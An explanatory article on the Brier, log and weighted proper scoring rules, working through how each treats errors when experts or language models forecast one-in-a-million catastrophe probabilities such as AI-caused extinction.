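# Scoring rules and question formats for eliciting tiny catastrophe probabilities from experts and AI models

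## What is a scoring rule, and why are tiny probabilities hard to elicit?

A scoring rule is a formula that converts a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Weather services and forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to find out who forecasts well and to give forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Both tasks get harder as the probability gets smaller, and people often assign catastrophes very small probabilities.

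Suppose a government asks two experts how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe within ten years. One answers 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 1,000,000, which is 10,000 times lower. The official who has to set a prevention budget wants to know which expert to believe and whether either gave their real estimate. The first may have rounded up to get attention, and the second may have rounded down to avoid looking foolish.

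Published estimates also differ widely. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, included a question about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's summary of the results, reports that the median expert put the probability by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The economist Tim Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

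Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. The usual shorthand for such estimates is p(doom), and as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction by it while others include the collapse of civilisation. Nobody can score a forecast like that. Harford describes the remedy of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting: tie the forecast to an objective measure, then set a deadline and wait. Once the outcome is clear, the question resolves, in the jargon of tournaments, and scoring can begin. (Harford adds, drily, that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans.)

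People can still disagree widely when the question is clear. In one large survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' closer agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what humans have written. At least in principle, we can find out who is right by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but not by counting how many people or models agree.

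### The two standard rules

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster attaches to an event. Write $p$ for the probability the forecaster believes, $q$ for the probability the forecaster reports, and $x$ for the outcome, which equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two scoring rules dominate in practice:

- The Brier score is $(q-x)^2$, the squared difference between report and outcome.
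- The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: $-\ln q$ if the event happens, $-\ln(1-q)$ if it does not.

Lower is better for both the Brier and log scores. A forecaster who reports a 30% chance of rain gets a Brier score of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. The log scores are 1.20 and 0.36. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses the same convention. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) reverses the signs, so higher is better. The sign doesn't change how forecasts rank, but the difference confuses readers who compare papers.

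The forecaster does not know $x$ in advance, and so has to weigh the two possible scores by their probabilities. The result is the expected score. If $S(q,1)$ is the score when the event happens and $S(q,0)$ the score when it does not, the expected score is

$$p\,S(q,1)+(1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

A scoring rule is proper if reporting $q=p$ gives the best expected score, whatever $p$ is. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

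The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes one line of algebra:

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 \;=\; p-2pq+q^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The first term, $p(1-p)$, does not depend on the forecaster's report. The second term is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so any dishonest report makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call it the regret, the extra expected loss from reporting $q$ when the probability is $p$.

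The expected log score is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is $-p/q+(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is negative below $q=p$, zero at $q=p$ and positive above it. The expected score, where lower is better, therefore has its only minimum at $q=p$, so the honest report is again the unique best one.

The algebra also works if $p$ is the actual chance of the event instead of the forecaster's belief. The same formula can therefore both encourage honesty and measure quality, the two uses that Gneiting and Raftery distinguish. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, point out that the term $p(1-p)$ is the same for everyone who answers the same question, so it cancels when one compares two forecasters. Over enough questions, the difference between their average Brier scores shows whose probabilities are closer to the true ones,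 even if the questions are about one-off events whose true probabilities nobody ever learns.

### How an improper rule goes wrong

The squaring in the Brier score can look like an arbitrary choice. Why not use the plain distance between report and outcome, $|q-x|$? The expected absolute error is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q \;=\; p+(1-2p)q,$$

and for any $p$ below one half this grows steadily with $q$. The best report is therefore 0. Take someone who believes that an event has a 10% chance:

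| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.1000 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.140 | 0.0925 | 0.346 |
| 10% (honest) | 0.180 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.260 | 0.1000 | 0.362 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

Under absolute error, this person nearly halves the expected penalty by reporting 0% instead of 10%, whereas 10% is the best report under either proper rule. If the official in the example used absolute error to pay the two experts for their catastrophe forecasts, both would do best to report 0, and their answers would not show that their probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000.

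Small adjustments to a proper rule can bring the problem back. The log score gives an infinite penalty when a forecaster reports 0 for something that then happens. This is awkward in software, so a programmer may put a floor under the probability that enters the logarithm. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who train a language model to forecast using proper scores as its reward in *AlphaBet*, point out that the log score with a floor is no longer exactly proper. With a floor of 0.001, every report of 0.001 or less gets the same score if the event happens, but lower reports get slightly better scores if it does not. So anyone whose belief is below about 0.0027, including a person who believes 1 in 1,000,000, does best by reporting 0.

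Ye and colleagues also found a subtler fault in a common training method. The model makes several forecasts for the same question, and the method compares each forecast's score with the group's average, then divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores. That spread can differ between outcomes, so dividing by it can give some outcomes more weight than others. Training may then favour a forecast other than the honest one. In their experiments, the division made the probability scores worse but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was correct, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the fault.

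### Where the rules came from

Glenn Brier originally proposed the Brier score to discourage this kind of gaming. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system". He observed that it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather.

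His formula adds up the squared errors for every category, here rain and no rain, so scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range of the single-event version. He illustrated it with ten forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would get the best average score, 0.42, by reporting 30% every time. Reporting 20% every time would give 0.44, and reporting 0% every time would give 0.60. The forecasts in his example varied from case to case and scored 0.19. Brier wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

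The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of properness to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

### Calibration

Unlike properness, which is a property of a scoring rule, calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. Forecasters can correct for poor calibration. Aldous and Bruss describe a gambler who finds that only 15% of the events he gave 20% occur. From then on, he can say 15% whenever he would instinctively say 20%.

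Calibration alone is a weak test. The forecaster who reported 30% on all ten of Brier's occasions was perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts did not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the aim of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are. Calibration is an even weaker test for rare events. If none of twenty possible disasters happens, an expert who gave each a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and an expert who gave each 1 in 1,000 both look well calibrated.

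### What properness leaves open

Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters who care only about their expected score do best by reporting what they believe, though their beliefs may still be wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. An official who picks a rule is therefore also deciding which kinds of error matter most. For example, if the true chance were 1 in 500, then of the two experts, the one who said 1 in 1,000,000 would have the better expected Brier score, while the one who said 1 in 100 would have the better expected log score.

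Some forecasters also have motives besides getting a good score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a dispute over whether proper scoring rules suit this subject. Some scholars hold that underestimating an extinction risk is a much worse mistake than overestimating it, and that the scoring should reflect this. Karger and colleagues disagree. They would collect unbiased forecasts first and have policymakers account for the difference in stakes when deciding what to do. Even if policymakers ignore every risk below, say, 1%, Karger and colleagues would educate them rather than adjust the forecasts.

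That seems right for the official with the budget, who can multiply an honest 1 in 1,000,000 by the size of the loss but can't correct for an unknown amount of exaggeration. But the argument assumes that a proper rule keeps forecasters honest at such low probabilities, and the standard theory supports that assumption less well there than at higher probabilities. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences from their analysis because they consider squared error clearly the wrong measure for them.

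Tiny probabilities are hard to elicit for four reasons. Near zero, a report can be wrong by a factor of thousands and barely change the expected score, so a forecaster gains little by being careful or candid. Few catastrophes happen, and many questions about them will stay open for decades, so evidence about who forecasts them well accumulates slowly. People and language models both handle very small numbers badly. And if the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a high probability may never collect the reward.

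## How do the Brier and log scores treat errors on a one-in-a-million event?

For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, the Brier score penalizes errors so little in expectation that forecasters have almost no reason to care whether they report 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000,000. The log score is far more sensitive, but its expected penalty for being wrong by a factor of a hundred is still very small.

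Let the true chance be $p$ and the report $q=mp$, so that $m$ is 100 for a hundredfold overstatement and 0.01 for a hundredfold understatement. The Brier regret is the squared distance:

$$(q-p)^2=p^2(m-1)^2.$$

To get the log regret, subtract the honest forecaster's expected score from the expected score of someone who reports $q$:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The first term equals $-p\ln m$. When $p$ and $q$ are both small, $\ln(1-q)$ is about $-q$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so the second term is about $q-p$, or $p(m-1)$. The log regret is therefore about

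$$p\,(m-1-\ln m).$$

For a forecast that is wrong by a given factor, the Brier regret scales with $p^2$ and the log regret with $p$. If a forecaster misjudges two events by the same factor and one is ten times rarer, the regret on the rarer event is a hundredth as large under the Brier score and a tenth as large under the log score.

Suppose the official with the prevention budget pays experts by score, at a million dollars a point, and the true chance is 1 in 1,000,000. These are the amounts an expert can expect to lose by giving a wrong report:

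| Report | Error | Brier regret | Brier loss (dollars) | Log regret | Log loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10,000 times too high | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 10,040 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 times too high | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 94 |
| 10⁻⁶ | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 times too low | 9.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.000001 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 |
| 0 | calls it impossible | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.000001 | infinite | infinite |

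The losses are small because the event almost never happens. When it doesn't, a forecaster who reported a small probability $q$ gets a Brier score of $q^2$ and a log score of about $q$, both close to a perfect 0. If the event happens, reports of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ get log scores of 9.2 and 18.4, but the forecaster's expected score weights that gap by one in a million. The Brier scores for these two reports are almost the same even if the event happens, at 0.9998 and 0.99999998.

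For small errors, the log regret is about the Brier regret, $(q-p)^2$, multiplied by $1/(2p(1-p))$. This factor is 2 when $p$ is 50%, about 500 at 1 in 1,000 and about 500,000 at 1 in 1,000,000. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two rules for an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. It had to rescale the Brier score to match the curvature of the log score to make the curves comparable by eye.

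### Overstating costs more than understating

Under the log score, a hundredfold overstatement of $p$ adds about $94p$ to the expected penalty, and a hundredfold understatement adds about $3.6p$. The addition for overstatement is 26 times as large, even though the log score gives an infinite penalty when an event assigned zero probability occurs.

This is because a forecaster who overstates the chance receives a small extra penalty every time the event fails to happen, which is nearly always, while one who understates it receives an extra penalty only when the event happens, and that penalty grows with the logarithm of the error. A report of 1 in a trillion is too low by a factor of a million, yet its expected penalty is only about $12.8p$, roughly that of a report 17 times too high. An understater would have to report about 10⁻⁴⁷ to have the same expected penalty as the person who said 1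 in 10,000. The expected penalty for understating becomes infinite only at a report of exactly zero.

If the two errors are instead the same distance from the true probability, the log score favours the forecast closer to 50%, as Machete (2011) proves in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*. He describes this as rewarding "erring on the side of caution". With a true chance of 10 in 10,000,000, reports of 19 and 1 in 10,000,000 are equally far off. The low report adds about five times as much to the expected penalty under the log score, while the Brier score penalises both equally.

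Both comparisons are correct, but the equal-ratio comparison is more useful here because experts' estimates of catastrophic risk tend to differ by multiples. Also, when the true probability is one in a million, a reported probability can be too low by at most one in a million, but it can be too high by much more.

### What is an honest answer from someone with two numbers in mind?

Suppose an expert gives equal weight to two theories about AI. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 under the first theory and 1 in 1,000,000 under the second. Under any strictly proper rule, the expert gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 1 in 200.

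The expected score, $p\,S(q,1)+(1-p)\,S(q,0)$, is linear in $p$, so averaging it over several possible values of $p$ gives the same expression with the mean in place of $p$. The expert therefore faces the same choice as someone who is sure that the chance is 0.5%. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the general version of this result, which also covers forecasts of quantities such as rainfall.

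The expected cost of reporting something else differs sharply between the rules:

| Report by the torn expert | Brier regret | Log regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the higher number) | 0.000025 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5% (the mean) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% (the geometric middle) | 0.000024 | 0.0147 |
| 0.0001% (the lower number) | 0.000025 | 0.0376 |

The log score penalizes a report of 1 in 10,000 nearly ten times as much as a report of the higher number. This geometric middle may seem like the natural compromise because it is a hundred times smaller than one number and a hundred times larger than the other.

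The median can also be far from the mean. Someone who spreads belief evenly across the orders of magnitude from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 has a median of 1 in 10,000 and a mean of about 1 in 920. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that what we intuitively call a person's true belief may be closer to the median.

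That may be right about ordinary speech, but the official with the budget needs the mean, because the expected number of deaths is the mean probability multiplied by the number who would die. However, the mean hides most of what the expert thinks. If the lower number were 1 in a billion, the report would still be about 0.5%. An official who wants to know about both theories has to ask about each separately.

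Forecasts from two different people call for a different method, because each person may know something the other doesn't. Neyman gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw a monster. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04% chance and splits the rest equally between the other two. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed only 49.98%. Logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric means and rescales them to sum to 1, gives it a much more sensible 94.6%. Neyman reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better on real data too. For the official's two experts, who said 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000, it gives about 1 in 10,000, while the plain average gives about 1 in 200.

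### Does the log score reward aiming high?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring gives forecasters a reason to inflate their estimates of AI risk. Under the log score, a forecaster who reports zero for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset, while overestimates of rare events are very hard to detect. They say that since nobody has a precise estimate of this risk, the rational choice is to "go with the higher end of their range of estimates".

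This is wrong for an expert who can put weights on the range and cares about the expected score. The best report is then the mean, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note in a footnote. The table partly supports them, since reporting 1% gives the torn expert a much smaller expected penalty than reporting 0.0001%, but that result depends on the equal weights. If the expert gives the higher number less than an 11% chance of being right, the lowest report has a better expected score than the highest. If the expert spreads belief evenly across the orders of magnitude, the two ends of the range are about equally bad.

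In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% has the same effects with the outcomes reversed. Lowering it improves the expected score for anyone whose real probability is below about 0.39%, because the small gain is then far more likely than the large loss, even though the size of the possible loss makes the change look like a terrible choice.

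Some experts have a range of probabilities in mind but no weights to put on them. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, because the classical theory assumes a precise belief and an expert who maximises expected utility. Suppose such an expert considers everything from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 possible and wants to minimise the largest possible regret. Under the log score, the best report is about 0.37%, well below the top of the range. If the expert instead wants to optimise the worst-case expected score, the best report is 1% under both the log and Brier scores, so the log score's infinite penalty is not the reason.

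Risk aversion gives Narayanan and Kapoor better support. A risk-averse forecaster dislikes a small chance of a terrible score, and can make that score less bad by reporting a higher probability. Suppose a forecaster would give up 0.43 points, at any level of wealth, to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses one point. If this forecaster believes the probability is 1 in 1,000,000, the best report is about 1 in 1,000 under the log score but only about 2.7 in 1,000,000 under the Brier score. If each point matters a tenth as much, the best report under the log score falls to 3.5 in 1,000,000.

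Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found that this kind of attitude to risk often distorts reports least under the log score. At one in a million, though, the log score can evidently distort them most, leading people to inflate tiny probabilities when a lot of money or reputation depends on the score. The effect is small when the stakes are low.

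### Which rule suits catastrophes better?

Karger and colleagues propose replacing the Brier score with the log score in tournaments on existential risk, because they want a rule that is more sensitive at low probabilities and makes forecasters very reluctant to call anything impossible. They also say their proposal keeps to rules that treat over- and underestimation symmetrically. The Brier score fits that description better than the log score, since its expected penalty is the same for over- and underestimates that are equally far from the true probability.

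*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives a simple example in favour of switching to the log score. The true chance of an event is 1 in 10, and one forecaster says 0 while another says 1 in 4. Their Brier regrets are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the forecaster who called the event impossible scores better. Jewson considers this the wrong verdict, and finds the problem more striking for rarer events. Under the log score, the forecaster who said 1 in 4 wins easily.

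But the log score fixes this only when the low forecast is zero or extremely close to it. When the true chance is 1 in 1,000,000, a forecast of 1 in 100,000,000 still has a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 10,000 under both rules. The log score therefore gives less protection against experts dismissing a catastrophe too readily than its infinite penalty for a forecast of zero suggests.

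Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, makes a more theoretical case for the log score. He starts from three requirements:

- Scores for separate forecasts should add up.
- The rule should be strictly proper.
- A score should depend only on the probability given to what happened, a property known as locality.

He shows that only the log score meets all three. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* strengthens a similar, older uniqueness result by dropping the assumption that the rule is smooth.

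A football example in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows why locality might matter. Before Brazil plays Ghana, one forecaster gives a Brazil win, a draw and a Brazil loss probabilities of 55%, 45% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Brazil wins. The first forecaster gets the better log score because they gave the actual result a higher probability. The second gets the better Brier score because that score also depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen.

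However, this argument does not apply to a yes-or-no question. Wikipedia's article *Scoring rule* notes that every rule is local in that case, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no". The argument does apply if the official asks about several levels of severity, such as no catastrophe, a tenth of humanity dying, and extinction.

Another argument for the log score also applies to yes-or-no questions. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, and Bayes' rule uses the same ratio to update one's trust in them. If the official trusted the two experts equally and the catastrophe happened, the odds would move to 10,000 to 1 in favour of the expert who said 1 in 100. If it didn't happen, they would move by about 1% the other way. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts using information theory*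 (Roulston and Smith, 2002) gives a related interpretation, in which the log score measures the returns of a gambler who divides the stake in proportion to the forecast probabilities and so loses everything if an outcome with no money on it happens.

The economist Reinhard Selten argued for the Brier score in 1998, partly because he thought the log score was too sensitive to small differences between tiny probabilities. He thought one wrong report of zero shouldn't ruin an otherwise good record. He also wanted the regret to stay the same if the truth and the report were swapped. Under the log score, reporting 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000,000 gives a regret of 0.000094, while the reverse gives 0.00036. The Brier regret is the same in both cases, and Neyman notes in his thesis that squared distance is essentially the only regret of this kind that is symmetric.

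Selten mainly wanted to compare theories with experimental data, where ignoring the difference between two tiny probabilities may be reasonable. That difference is harder to ignore when eight billion lives are at stake. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance means 8,000. Selten is right that a single event can produce an enormous difference in log scores, but the expected score penalty for a wrong report is still very small.

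*Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses the log score, partly because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. The earthquake researchers think the Brier score can be useful where overconfidence is less dangerous, but that condition doesn't fit extinction risk well.

### Floors and ceilings

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which studied data from Good Judgment Open, found that forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 were "not uncommon". Using the log score would have required replacing those forecasts with less extreme ones, and the paper found no good reason to choose one replacement over another, so it used the Brier score.

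Metaculus avoids the problem by accepting yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%. Its Baseline score, a rescaled log score, gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. The limits keep scores between −897 and +99.9. On questions with a numerical answer, such as a death toll, Metaculus adds a small uniform component to every forecast so that no possible answer gets zero probability.

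These limits do less damage than the floor inside the logarithm that Ye and colleagues criticise, which can make it best to report zero. On Metaculus, someone who believes 0.2% still does best by reporting 0.2%. But anyone who believes less than 0.1% does best by reporting 0.1%, so beliefs of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in a billion look the same. The official's two experts differ by a factor of 10,000, but their forecasts on Metaculus could differ by at most a factor of ten. If no catastrophe happened, their Baseline scores would be about 98.6 and 99.9.

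If a platform lowered the smallest probability people can report from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, the worst possible log-score penalty would only triple, from 6.9 to 20.7.

### Which rule pays for the work?

An expert can be honest without putting much thought into a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a complaint of this sort about the points system Metaculus used until late 2023. The system was proper, but on many questions a forecaster could gain points even with the worst possible forecast. Someone short of time could do well by answering a thousand questions at random instead of researching a few.

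*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) uses a biased coin to model an expert's incentive to gather evidence. The coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The expert can flip it any number of times, at a fixed cost per flip, before forecasting the next flip. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the expert's estimate of the chance of heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The expert stops when another flip would cost more than it is expected to add to the reward.

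To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that a perfectly informed expert earns the same on average under each. They then derive an index proportional to the expert's average error when flips are cheap, so lower is better. The log score's index is 0.260, close to the best possible 0.253, and the Brier score's is 0.279. But if the official minds large errors far more than small ones, the Brier score performs better.

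The averages reveal little about rare events, because only one coin in 10,000 has a chance of heads below 1 in 10,000. A formula in the same paper implies that, when flips are cheap enough, an expert paid by the log score makes about the same number of flips whatever the coin's bias. Under the Brier score, the number is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance of heads. At one in a million, the expert paid by the Brier score would make about 460 times fewer flips than the one paid by the log score.

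Hartline, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, use a different model and also find that the Brier score can perform poorly, in their case very far from the best rule for rewarding people who gather information. They find that averaging the scores from many separate questions, as tournaments commonly do, can be very far from the best too.

Even the log score gives little reward for work on very rare events. Suppose the coin keeps coming up tails. After 10,000 flips, the expert's estimate is about 1 in 10,000, and it takes about 990,000 more flips to bring it down to 1 in 1,000,000. If the lower estimate is correct, the improvement in expected score from the extra flips is worth 94 dollars under the log score and one cent under the Brier score, at the official's rate of a million dollars a point. The extra flips are worth making only if each costs less than a hundredth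 of a cent under the log score, or about a millionth of a cent under the Brier score.

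## Can a scoring rule be made to weigh tiny probabilities more heavily?

Yes, because every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has a weight function that sets how much an error counts at each probability. A designer can put as much weight near zero as they like, and forecasters will still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The drawback is the large penalty when the rare event does happen.

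### People with different thresholds

Suppose a precaution costs $t$ units and would prevent a loss of 1 unit. It is worth buying only if the probability of the loss is above $t$, so $t$ is the buyer's threshold for acting. For example, a government that could prevent a disaster for a thousandth of what the damage would cost should do so if the risk is above 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the true probability is $p$ and everyone hears a report $q$ that is too high. People with thresholds between $p$ and $q$ pay $t$ to avoid an expected loss of only $p$, so each wastes $t-p$. If the report is too low, people with thresholds between $q$ and $p$ go without a precaution they should have bought, and each is worse off by $p-t$ on average. Everyone else makes the same decision as they would have made with the true probability. If $\omega(t)$ is the weight on people with threshold $t$, the total waste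 is

$$\int_p^q (t-p)\,\omega(t)\,dt.$$

The regret of every smooth proper scoring rule has this form. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of this result in 1966, and Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) gave a more general one that covers essentially all proper rules. So $\omega(t)$ measures how much the designer of a rule cares about people who would act if the risk exceeded $t$.

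Conversely, any weight function $\omega(q)$ that is never negative gives a proper scoring rule, as Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) show in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. The slope of the regret with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)\,\omega(q)$, which is never positive below $p$ and never negative above it, so no report beats the honest one. The scores themselves follow from the weight function: $S(q,0)$ rises with slope $q\,\omega(q)$, and $S(q,1)$ falls with slope $(1-q)\,\omega(q)$.

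The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold, so only a ten-thousandth of its total weight falls on thresholds below 1 in 10,000. The log score has a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$ at threshold $t$. Near zero that is about $1/t$, so every factor of ten gets about the same weight. For example, the thresholds between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 together count about as much as those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

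A designer can also put all the weight on one threshold. If the official with the prevention budget will pay for a programme only when the risk is above 1 in 1,000, a rule with all its weight there is proper and measures exactly what the official needs for that decision. It isn't strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 gets the same score by reporting 1 in 2,000. Both reports are below the threshold and lead to the same decision.

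Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses Schervish's theorem to argue that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions that person expects to face, and that someone will usually need different rules for different propositions. On this view, one could reasonably score rain forecasts with the Brier score and extinction forecasts with a different rule.

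### Moving the weight towards zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, needed to score estimates of probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They start from the family of weight functions $\omega(t)=t^{-\alpha}$, in which a larger $\alpha$ moves weight towards zero. For a report of $q=mp$, the regret is

$$p^{\,2-\alpha}\int_1^m (u-1)\,u^{-\alpha}\,du.$$

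Four values of $\alpha$ give simple formulas:

- $\alpha=0$ gives $p^2(m-1)^2/2$, which is half the Brier regret.
- $\alpha=1$ gives $p\,(m-1-\ln m)$, the approximation to the log regret for small probabilities.
- $\alpha=1.5$ gives $2\sqrt{p}\,(\sqrt m+1/\sqrt m-2)$.
- $\alpha=2$ gives $\ln m+1/m-1$, the Itakura–Saito loss.

The formula for $\alpha=1.5$ stays the same if $m$ is replaced by $1/m$, so overstating and understating the probability by the same factor produce equal regret. When $\alpha$ is above 1.5, understating produces more regret. At $\alpha=2$ the regret doesn't depend on the true probability, so an estimate that is wrong by a given factor has the same regret whether the truth is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

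Suppose the true chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The official's two experts, who said 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000, are then each wrong by a factor of 100:

| $\alpha$ | Regret of the high expert (1 in 100) | Regret of the low expert (1 in 1,000,000) | Low expert's score if the catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000049 | 0.0000000049 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.0094 | 0.00036 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 1,996 |
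| 2 | 3.6 | 94.4 | 999,985 |

The last column sets each rule so that a report of 100% would have scored 0. The rows use different scales, so the experts' regrets should be compared only within a row. The high expert's regret is 10,000 times the low expert's at $\alpha=0$ and 26 times at $\alpha=1$. They tie at $\alpha=1.5$, and at $\alpha=2$ the low expert's regret is 26 times the high expert's. For small probabilities, the Itakura–Saito loss ($\alpha=2$) roughly reverses the log score's ($\alpha=1$) relative penalties for reports that are too high and too low.

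The rule with equal treatment has a precedent in machine learning. Boosting, a popular method that combines many crude classifiers, minimises a loss that Buja and colleagues convert into a proper scoring rule. A forecaster scores $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ if the event happens and $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ if it doesn't. The rule's weight function is proportional to $(t(1-t))^{-3/2}$, so near zero it behaves like the rule with $\alpha=1.5$.

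The threshold reading helps in choosing between these rules. If decision-makers' thresholds are spread evenly over the factors of ten, with as many around 1 in 1,000,000 as around 1 in 100, the weight depends on whether their losses or the prices of their precautions differ. If they all stand to lose the same amount and their precautions differ in price, adding up their waste gives the log score's weight, $1/t$. If the precautions all cost the same and the losses differ, someone with a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000 stands to lose a million times the price, so the weight becomes $1/t^2$, as in the Itakura–Saito loss. The official is asking about one catastrophe, which would do the same damage whatever a precaution costs. That seems to favour the log score, unless most of the available precautions are very cheap compared with the damage.

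### What the extra weight costs

Written as a score for a single outcome, the Itakura–Saito loss is

$$\frac{x}{q}+\ln q,$$

where $x$ is again the outcome, 1 or 0. The expected score is $p/q+\ln q$, with its minimum at $q=p$. Someone who reports 1 in 1,000,000 scores −13.8 if nothing happens and about a million if the event occurs. Someone who reports 1 in 100 scores −4.6 or 95. The lower report is therefore about nine points better almost every time, until the one time it is a million points worse.

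The rule fails when the reported probability is zero. Lower scores are better, and if the event doesn't happen, the score is minus infinity, which only an infinitely bad later score could offset. Buja and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they knew of no proposed rule with unlimited rewards of this kind. Parulekar and Liu instead use the weight $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$, which keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero.

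Because anyone can multiply a scoring rule by a constant, a fairer comparison gives every rule the same maximum fine. Suppose the official sets the scale so that the low expert would pay a million dollars if the catastrophe happened. With a true chance of 1 in 10,000, the experts' expected losses from their wrong reports are:

| $\alpha$ | High expert (dollars) | Low expert (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
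| 0 | 98 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 737 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 94 |

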